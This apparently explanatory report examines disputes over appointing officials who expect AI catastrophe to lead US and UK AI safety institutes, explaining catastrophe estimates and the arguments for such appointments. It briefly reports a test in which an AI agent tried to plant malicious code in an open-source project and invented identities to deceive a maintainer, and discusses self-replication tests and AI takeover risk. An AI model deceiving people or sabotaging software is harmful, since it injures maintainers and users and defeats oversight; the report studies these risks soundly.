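# Should officials who expect an AI catastrophe lead government AI safety bodies?

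## What government AI safety bodies do and what a catastrophe estimate is

Since 2023 several governments have set up organisations to test the most capable AI systems, advise on their risks or regulate the companies that build them. In April 2024 one of these bodies, the US AI Safety Institute, appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano, a researcher, had said publicly that he saw a substantial chance that AI would lead to catastrophe. His is the best known of several such appointments, some only proposed, which have caused an argument about whether people who hold that view should have these jobs.

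The argument is hard to follow without two pieces of background. Jobs in "AI safety" differ greatly in how much power they give the holder over others. People also estimate different things when they put a number on an AI catastrophe, often without specifying what.

### Three kinds of post

Officials in technical posts design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Those in regulatory posts have the legal power to make rules, keep a model off the market or start proceedings that can lead to a fine. Those in coordinating or advisory posts bring departments together and advise a president or prime minister, but they have no test laboratory and can't impose penalties.

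The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as a technical body in November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute is "not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and will not be responsible for release decisions. The paper lists four areas for early tests: capabilities that help criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The loss-of-control tests check whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene.

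In July 2026, for example, the institute ran AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) through 122 cybersecurity tests in four days and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to measure maximum capability, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave for ordinary customers.

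The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it has no legal right to access the models it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Companies have mostly cooperated so far. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute their recent core models before release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a right of access among the gaps in British safeguards, along with the lack of a "power to stop".

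The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does have powers of that sort, and has had them since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a ladder in the EU's AI Act:

- Under Article 91 the Office can demand technical documents from a company that makes general-purpose AI models.
- If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if need be.
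- Where it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can enforce all of this with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it imposes them directly rather than through national regulators. It is unclear how often the Office will use its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Office prefers to start with technical talks with companies and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks fail. Christoph adds that the unit in charge of the riskiest models is small.

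The current example of a coordinating post is in the White House. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the White House has released little detail, and relies on press reports of the Force's charter. According to those reports, the Force works with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and others, and has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI's risks and the possible costs of too much regulation. One question it will study is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. The Force can recommend such a requirement but can't enact it. The job can still be important, because Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are among the reported members,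 and an adviser who works with them may well change policy more than a regulator who never issues a fine.

These categories overlap. Technical bodies also give advice, which involves judgement that no test can supply. UK AISI has no power over any company, but the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, evidently listens to it. In November 2026 he told a committee of lawmakers that UK AISI believes, though it is not certain, that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the remark alongside his plan to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

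### The US institute

The best-known dispute concerns the US institute, which has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records the 2024 appointments and shows that Christiano was one member of a leadership team, ranking below the director, Elizabeth Kelly.

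In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a turn towards the commercial potential of AI and the administration's preference for light regulation, with safety testing to continue. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "super intelligence" for now has the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" had before, so the centre's work is not limited to machines cleverer than people.

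Under all three names, the institute has been a technical body that relies on voluntary cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of American and foreign models, and help with voluntary standards. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, which the British founding paper names explicitly. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a safety tester and shows how much the post has changed since 2024.

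The list includes no power to block a release. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls on officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That section of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency, a spy agency, decides which models the scheme covers, and the institute's head has no vote in that decision.

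Ten days after that order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* recounts. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month. Lutnick's notice, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, bases the withdrawal on an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control arm. So a Commerce Secretary can take a model off the market for some weeks, but the head of the institute, a few levels below in the same department, has no such power.

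The institute is also small and has no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Chris Fall, the last permanent director, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in.

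### What a catastrophe estimate states

A catastrophe estimate, or "p(doom)" in slang, is a person's stated probability that AI causes a disaster such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, as an insurer counts past house fires, so the number expresses a degree of belief based on a series of judgements about what AI systems people will build, how those systems will behave and who will intervene.

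The number therefore means little without the question, which people tend to leave out when they quote it. The question can vary in several ways.

A catastrophe estimate depends on which outcomes it counts. Human extinction is the narrowest. AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, is broader because people might survive it. Some people also count disasters in which humans stay in charge, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic, but others leave those out because the AI did what its user wanted.

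A catastrophe estimate also depends on the period it covers, such as until 2030, this century or all of the future. The probability can only stay the same or rise as the period gets longer.

The conditions matter most, I would say, if one had to pick, because speakers so often leave them silent.

Many estimates assume that somebody builds AI able to outdo people at nearly all work. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the overall probability is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it exists, so the overall probability can't be higher than the conditional one. Other estimates assume that nobody takes precautions beyond today's. A high estimate of this kind is a warning, and the person who gives it may expect people to act on it. UK AISI's view, as Burnham relayed it, is also conditional, since it applies "on the current course", and it includes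 no date or probability.

An invented candidate, Ruth, shows how much a catastrophe estimate can vary with its wording. She thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds AI of this kind by 2050. If that happens, she puts the chance that humans permanently lose control at 40% if nobody adds precautions, and at 20% allowing for the precautions she expects from governments and companies. If humans lose control, she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone dies.

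| Question put to Ruth | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If somebody builds such AI by 2050 and nobody adds precautions, will humans lose control of it? | 40% |
| If somebody builds it by 2050, will humans lose control, given the precautions she expects? | 20% |
| Will humans lose control of such AI built by 2050? | 10% (half of 20%) |
| Will such AI built by 2050 cause human extinction? | 5% (half of 10%) |

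Ruth's beliefs are the same in the top row and the bottom one, so a newspaper could call her an alarmist at 40% or a moderate at 5% and quote her correctly both times. Changing the date also changes her answer. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody builds such AI by 2100, and her other beliefs stay the same, her estimate for extinction rises from 5% to 9%. Two people who both say "10%" may also disagree widely, if one means extinction by 2030 and the other means loss of control at any time. Christiano has published different figures for differently worded questions.

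People with large estimates are often called "doomers", and many of them object to the label. Critics mostly use it as a put-down, though some people use it for themselves, usually as a joke. The word suggests someone who has given up, which poorly describes a person applying for a government job to prevent the disaster. It also groups people who say 95% with people who say 10%, who think a good outcome is much more likely than a bad one. "High estimate" is a plainer term, and here it means a catastrophe estimate of about 10% or more. That threshold is a convention with no official standing, and Ruth's estimate can be above or below it depending on the question she is asked.

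Suppose two candidates for the same post are equally able and would work under the same rules. Asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, with the outcome, date and conditions defined identically, one answers 1% and the other 20%. The dispute comes down to whether the higher estimate should count for the second candidate, against them, or not at all.

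## The disputed appointments

The real appointments have been less clear-cut than the choice between those two candidates. The dispute concerns Paul Christiano, Ian Hogarth, Collin Burns and Chris Fall. Christiano is the only one whose published estimates of the chance of catastrophe became part of the argument, but colleagues reportedly objected mostly to his connections. Much of what people repeat about these cases comes from anonymous sources, so it matters who said what.

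### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, about a month before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over it. The report cited at least two people with direct knowledge of the situation who asked for anonymity. It said NIST employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members give priority to AI risk. Longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism, gives great weight to humanity's long-term future.

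One of the sources also complained about procedure, alleging that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The choice supposedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, although VentureBeat described the post as non-political. A scientist at a measurement agency could object to a cabinet member choosing who fills such a post without holding any view on whether AI will take over the world.

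In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to complain that it was planning research grants connected with the new institute and had not announced a competitive process for them. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that VentureBeat describes as having ties to effective altruism. So when Christiano's name came up three months later, there was already a dispute about whether outsiders from that movement were getting favourable treatment.

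Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, was the only expert VentureBeat quoted by name. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. He also thought fast hiring was worth celebrating, because the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. The agency was used to carefully measuring things that exist, and now it had to set up tests for hypothetical risks. He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away NIST's best scientists. Kaushik did not confirm that anyone had threatened to leave.

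It is unclear how much of this happened. VentureBeat did not say how many staff were involved or whether its sources worked at NIST, so its report would fit two angry colleagues about as well as a widespread revolt. After the appointment became official, reporters looked for public statements from NIST employees who were leaving or considering it, and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, so there was no official denial either.

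That silence is decent evidence against a mass walkout, which would have been hard to hide at an agency full of scientists with public reputations. It is much weaker evidence against a few people having complained and stayed, or having left without telling anyone why. No one has supported the stronger claim that NIST staff revolted. Most likely, some people objected strongly enough for somebody to call a reporter, but the threats involved few staff or came to nothing.

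### The job Christiano took

On 16 April 2024 Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment together with four others. NIST lists them as Adam Russell (chief vision officer), Mara Campbell (acting chief operating officer and chief of staff), Rob Reich (senior adviser) and Mark Latonero (head of international engagement). They joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, whom the department had named in February. In her statement, Raimondo praised the group's talent but did not mention the reported threats or anyone's views about catastrophe. Her role in the announcement is consistent with the claim that she chose Christiano herself, but also with her having only approved someone else's choice.

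Christiano's duties were technical. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, the most capable at the time, focusing on capabilities relevant to national security. He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and reduce any risks found. Neither he nor the institute had the power to block a model's release.

On paper, Christiano was well qualified for the job. He has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend. There he pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and that became a standard part of how companies build chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project there to test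 companies' models from outside. That project later became the separate organisation METR.

The project had already done work similar to the government job. In 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, for signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help, and found it ineffective at this. The group that reported this reassuring result was led by a man whom newspapers would soon call a doomer.

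### Christiano's numbers

Press coverage in April 2024 mostly reduced Christiano's view to one figure, a 50% chance that AI development ends in "doom". He had said something close to that on the *Bankless* podcast in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover in which humans die at something like 10% to 20%, then added that overall "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

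Later that month he published a fuller set of numbers in a blog post. He said he wrote it largely because people were misinterpreting the podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover further down the line, by smarter AI which those systems build | 7% |
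| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die in that period because of a takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The rows overlap, so adding up the three large figures would count some disasters twice. The 22% for takeover is the sum of 15% and 7%. The 20% for mass death is the sum of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to invent. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and a further 15% for everything else that could permanently spoil the future while people are still alive and nominally in charge, such as a lasting dictatorship propped up by AI.

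The "50-50" remark is closest to the 46% estimate. AI taking control and mass death from any cause each make up less than half of that 46%. A reader who took the headline to mean "he thinks there's a 50% chance that AI kills us all" therefore overestimated his figure by a factor of more than two. The error is probably larger, because by "most humans" Christiano meant more than half of them, which is well short of extinction. He also said that a world run by AI systems that don't share human values "may not even be an objectively terrible future", though he expected it to be pretty bad on average.

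Still, the journalists who wrote "50%" did not make up the figure, and Christiano's estimates are high even in the fuller version. All three of his main figures are above 10%, this report's threshold for a high estimate. So is his 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build, which is his narrowest takeover estimate relevant to the institute's work.

He attached unusually strong warnings to the numbers. He wrote that they were best guesses and didn't come from a calibrated model. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything in between. He said readers should treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", a joking way of saying that the difference between 15% and 22% is mostly noise. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he wrote that he wouldn't recommend deferring to that number, and definitely not to the others.

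These caveats complicate the arguments on both sides. Supporters who want Christiano in office because he has seen the danger clearly can't put much weight on a 22% estimate that he tells them not to rely on. If opponents want him out because he believes in a 50% chance of doom, they have to explain why a belief he held so loosely would determine how he runs a cybersecurity test.

In the comments under the post, he added that his numbers allowed for the efforts he expected people to make against the risk. When a reader asked about a world without such efforts, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% instead of 15%, and at perhaps 80% to 90% if nobody ever made any effort at all. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since even a company that only wants a working product will do some safety work. His answers in the post and its comments ranged from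 15% to 90% without his changing his mind, much as the invented Ruth's did.

### Christiano after 2024

Christiano was head of safety from 2024 to 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction to a series of lectures Christiano gave in late 2026. He therefore stayed through the change of president in January 2025 and the institute's renaming that June. Of the disputed US appointees, he had published the most alarming estimates and
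stayed by far the longest. The Trump administration evidently did not regard those estimates as a reason to remove him straight away, and there is no public sign that he left in a dispute.

He is still an adviser to the institute, though his main job is once again leading the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and on the board committee that oversees the company's safety and security practices. Because the institute tests OpenAI's models, his role in governing OpenAI arguably deserves more scrutiny than his probability estimates do. Wiblin fairly stresses that Christiano doesn't work for the company and gave the lectures in a personal capacity, but this doesn't remove the potential conflict of interest.

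In those lectures he said that if people built AI by the fastest and easiest route, the odds of a takeover would be roughly even. He hoped the true probability was much lower, because developers won't take the very fastest route, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. As in 2023, he warned that no such estimate is based on a quantitative model or a set of similar past events.

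His current estimate of even odds is best compared with the roughly 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, and by that measure his view has hardly changed. The 22% he gave that year was for a different question. His sense of the timing is much more urgent, though. His 2023 estimates covered the period after somebody builds powerful AI, without saying when that would be. He now speaks of a high risk of takeover within three years and of some risk within six to twelve months. He said nothing so urgent in public before he took the government job, so the 2024 dispute over his appointment was not about this view.

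### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Britain had made a similar choice ten months before the United States did, with much less fuss. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI", a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He wrote that such a system could escape human control and might make humanity obsolete or extinct. One remedy he suggested was to confine the most ambitious work to a single, highly secure facility run by governments and outlaw it everywhere else. He argued that the danger was real and that companies were running towards it, but he didn't estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe.

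In June, about nine weeks later, Rishi Sunak's government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million to spend. The taskforce became UK AISI that November, and he stayed on as chair.

The essay was recent and prominent, so ministers must have known his views when they appointed him. They may well have chosen him partly because of it. Sunak was about to make AI safety a theme of his premiership and host an international summit on it, and an investor who had made money from AI and was now publicly alarmed by it suited that plan.

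In the following months, critics complained that the government was paying too much attention to far-off catastrophe and too little to harms AI was already causing. That was largely a complaint about policy and would have applied to any chair who carried out that policy. Hogarth's investments raised a more personal concern, because a body that tests AI companies' products needs a chair with no financial stake in the results.

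Hogarth's appointment caused less trouble than Christiano's for two reasons. The taskforce was new, so it had no long-serving scientists with an institutional culture to defend, whereas the American institute was added to an agency founded in 1901. Hogarth had also made his argument in an essay, which is harder to fit into a headline than Christiano's "50%", even when the argument is at least as alarming.

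### Collin Burns's few days

Accounts conflict most over the shortest of these appointments. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute. Within days the department had chosen Chris Fall instead.

The department's version reached the public through the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department spokesman's formal statement was only about Fall.

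The *Washington Post* reported that the administration had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* gives the same reason, says he lasted four days and calls him Fall's predecessor. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November said the director "was hired and then fired within days".

Some of this conflict is about whether Burns ever held the post. The department either changed its mind about a candidate who was still filling in forms or dismissed a director who had already started. This was unclear even in Mitchell's article, which originally said that Burns would leave the institute but was later corrected to remove that line. The difference is small for most purposes, because in either case the government offered him the job, he accepted, and it then took the job away.

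The reason is a bigger question, and the accounts of it don't contradict each other. An official could truthfully cite "a different direction" even if the Anthropic connection was the only reason. The circumstances make the Anthropic explanation easy to believe. The company had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Putting one of its recent researchers in charge of the government's AI tests around the same time would have been awkward for the White House.

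The feud with Anthropic seems to explain the decision better than a general rule about former employees would, though this is an inference that no official has confirmed on the record. An ordinary conflict of interest could justify the decision, since the institute tests Anthropic's models. But it also tests OpenAI's models, Burns had worked there too, and none of these accounts mentions OpenAI as a problem.

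Burns doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the coverage of his removal doesn't quote one. At OpenAI he led research on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for humans overseeing machines smarter than they are. People who choose that topic usually take loss of control seriously, but many of them would put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. On the available evidence, the dispute over Burns was about an employer, though his case often comes up alongside Christiano's as if it were another fight over "doomers" in government.

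### Chris Fall and the vacancy

Fall had the background of a conventional science administrator. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, also lists jobs as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and in defence programmes at the White House science office. Fall had no known estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and had not recently worked at a company whose models he would be testing. If the problem with earlier picks had been their opinions or former employers, Fall should have avoided it.

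The department gave no reason when Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates to succeed him for several weeks. That account is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the institute's "next Director", said he brought the scientific leadership it needed, and did not mention a short stay. The department may have always planned a temporary appointment without saying so, or the appointment may have become temporary later.

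Raman, who had been running NIST only since 30 June, took over as acting director, and the department said it expected to announce a permanent one within weeks. *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, still described him as leading both organisations in September. By 8 November, sixteen weeks after resigning, Fall still had no permanent successor, and none is known to have been appointed since.

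A new director's responsibilities have also become less clear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by the news site The Information that the administration plans to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute about six months earlier.

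Burns left and Fall arrived in April, six months before October. If the report is right, Fall shared the management of his institute with the White House from around the time he started. That could help explain why he left so soon, although nobody involved has said so. The whole account comes from unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the department could immediately be reached for comment.

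The top AI post at the White House has also changed hands. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that David Sacks stepped down from it earlier in the year. With so much turnover among people of such different backgrounds, a director's views on catastrophe can't be the main factor in how long he keeps the job.

| Person | Post | Published estimate | Objection raised | Outcome |
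|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute, from April 2024 | 22% AI takeover; 20% most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI; 46% future irreversibly damaged (April 2023) | Ties to effective altruism and longtermism, and a rushed hiring process, both according to unnamed sources; "doomer" views, according to named critics | Served until 2026 under two administrations; still an adviser |
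| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the British taskforce that became UK AISI, from June 2023 | None in his *Financial Times* essay | Mostly to the government's focus on catastrophe; his AI investments were a possible conflict | Stayed on as chair when the taskforce became UK AISI |
| Collin Burns | Director of the US institute, April 2026 | None found | Ties to Anthropic, according to press accounts; the Commerce Department gave no specific reason | Out within days, perhaps before he formally started |
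| Chris Fall | Director of the US institute, April to July 2026 | None found | None on record about his views | Resigned after about three months; no permanent successor by November 2026 |

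## The case for appointing officials with high estimates

Chris Fall had no known estimate, and he too lasted only a short time as director, leaving after three months. His short tenure doesn't show that someone with a high estimate would be a good choice, so people who defend such appointments need other arguments. They make two claims. The weaker is that a high estimate shouldn't disqualify a person who can do the job. The stronger is that a high estimate is itself a qualification, so a government choosing between two equally able candidates should prefer the one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% over the one who puts it at 1%.

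Divyansh Kaushik makes only the weak claim. He called Christiano "extremely qualified", referring to his skill. He also told VentureBeat that the Commerce Department's leaders had to make sure any appointment stayed true to NIST's science and methods, a condition he would apply to anyone.

It is harder to find a named person who makes the strong claim. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist until 2026, comes closest. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked him about researchers at AI companies who are very concerned about safety, he said many of them should leave and join governments. But his reason was that the companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government. He thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He wants these people for what they know, and he doesn't suggest that a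 higher estimate makes someone a better official. Rishi Sunak's choice of Ian Hogarth, weeks after Hogarth's alarming essay, looks more like the strong claim in practice, though that depends on a guess about what ministers were thinking.

### Expertise

Supporters usually argue first that officials with high estimates have the technical skill for the job. Most of the early tests for loss of control came from people who feared what they would find. Christiano's nonprofit ran its tests on GPT-4 before the US or UK government had an institute to do it. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. When Elizabeth Kelly stepped down as director of the US institute in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the American government could match its technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting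 of standards agency*). She was not a neutral judge of her own staff, but nobody has named a government group with comparable skill.

A rule against estimates of 10% or more would exclude some prominent people. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may cover more than extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, would be hard to classify, because when an interviewer asked him in 2011 about the chance of disaster from badly built AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He is quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page that gathers alarming quotations.

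These men are unlikely to apply for jobs at NIST, but if they would fail the test, many researchers who have worked alongside them probably would too. The effect on AI researchers in general would be smaller. A list of published estimates hosted by PrivacyTools cites a survey of researchers whose median answer was 5%, so at least half of those who answered would pass. The rule would mainly reduce the supply of specialists in loss of control, and governments already have too few senior ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that UK AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than experienced researchers.

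Excluding candidates whose stated estimates are too high would also penalise candour. Irving thinks the most likely scenario is superintelligent AI within two to three years, and when an interviewer asked him when to slow down, he said "Now." He gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that interview or in either of his written accounts of the job. A rule based on stated estimates could admit Irving and exclude Christiano, who published his. Researchers who wanted these jobs would soon learn to keep their estimates private, and the government would know less about the people it was hiring.

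The objection is that people can have the skills without the belief. Worried people dominate this kind of testing because worry drew them to it, and a good engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could learn the methods. For some dangers, other people clearly have the expertise. Senator Ted Budd called the National Security Agency's knowledge of cybersecurity "world-class" in a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and nobody needs a view on AI takeover to look for software flaws. Governments could also hire neutral managers and have the worried specialists advise them from outside.

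Supporters can accept most of this and still argue that outside advice is a poor substitute. Irving found that other governments listened much more readily when UK AISI presented its own research together with work by independent groups such as METR than when those groups approached them directly. That is a decent reason to have such specialists on staff but a weaker reason to put one in charge, and it will get weaker as more people learn to run the tests. The expertise argument supports the weak claim well, but it gives no reason to prefer the 20% candidate when both candidates have the same skills, which is the case the strong claim is about.

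### Motivation

Supporters also argue that people who take the danger seriously will give up more to work on it. In December 2023, Irving agreed to leave DeepMind for UK AISI, and he started the following April. He said he moved mainly because he thought that AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments had too few technical people helping society coordinate on reducing the risk. He consulted many people, and all but one told him the institute was the better choice.

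Irving also described the move to government as a personal relief. Safety work inside an AI company makes models safer, but it also helps the company build stronger ones faster. He thought the benefits outweighed this drawback in many cases, but he was uneasy living with the trade-off day to day, and a government job removed it.

This argument usually involves pay. UK AISI advertises that most offers for such research jobs fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times the top of that range. Irving doesn't mention money in either of his accounts, so his case is better evidence of conviction than of financial sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher outside government, made a clearer sacrifice. He quit Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, two months before his company shares would have become his, he told Axios.

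Sacrifices like Coxon's help counter the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing. Many people read an alarming post that month by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, as either a blunder or an attempt to promote the company before it sold shares to the public. Someone who has given up their shares has little to gain from such promotion. An official who keeps a stake in their former company is open to more suspicion, even if their estimate is low.

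The job also includes dull work with no immediate reward. In 2024, tests by UK AISI and others had so far found only limited risks, according to TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), but Irving was leading research on what to do if later tests found serious ones. Much of this research concerned "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He worked on what a safety case would need for models much stronger than any that existed. An official who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to spend years on this work.

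Critics reply that people who give something up prove they are sincere but can still be wrong, and that they may also use a job to advance their cause. Irving did arrive with goals beyond testing, which were to inform governments about the risks and help them coordinate. Within days of starting, he was advising on the wording of the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. This was also policy work, although he says he did it to get the technical details right.

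Supporters compare this with public health, where nobody minds if an epidemiologist chose the profession out of fear of epidemics. A recruit with no strong views may also have other loyalties, such as to a past or future employer. The comparison is imperfect because epidemics have happened many times and everyone agrees they are real. A better reply is that a tester who fears catastrophe can still report good news. TIME's description of limited risks dates from Irving's time at the institute, so his fears evidently didn't stop the institute from finding that the models of the day posed little danger.

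Motivation gives some support to the strong claim, because it explains why the estimate itself might make someone better at the job. But a person's estimate is only loosely related to their motivation. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and thinks that intolerable may work as hard as someone who says 30%, and we can't tell from Irving's case where he falls.

### Unequal errors

Many people outside the field are persuaded by the argument that a missed danger is harder to correct than a false alarm. An official who misses a real danger may never get a chance to fix the mistake, while one who raises a false alarm causes a delay and can then withdraw the alarm.

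Irving explained the difference to 80,000 Hours with a made-up example. Suppose that at the level of superintelligence, 20% of attempts produce a model that doesn't work well, and 20% produce one that takes over the world. If the model works poorly, the company notices, loses a generation of progress and tries again using what it learned. After a takeover, nobody gets to try again. Christiano made a similar argument about testing before he joined the US institute. He wrote that people faced a much larger risk from underestimating a model's abilities than from causing an accident while testing them.

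A delay prevents more expected harm than it causes when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the delay would remove, *L* is the harm of the catastrophe and *D* is the harm caused by the delay. Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *D* ÷ (*r* × *L*). The figures below are invented.

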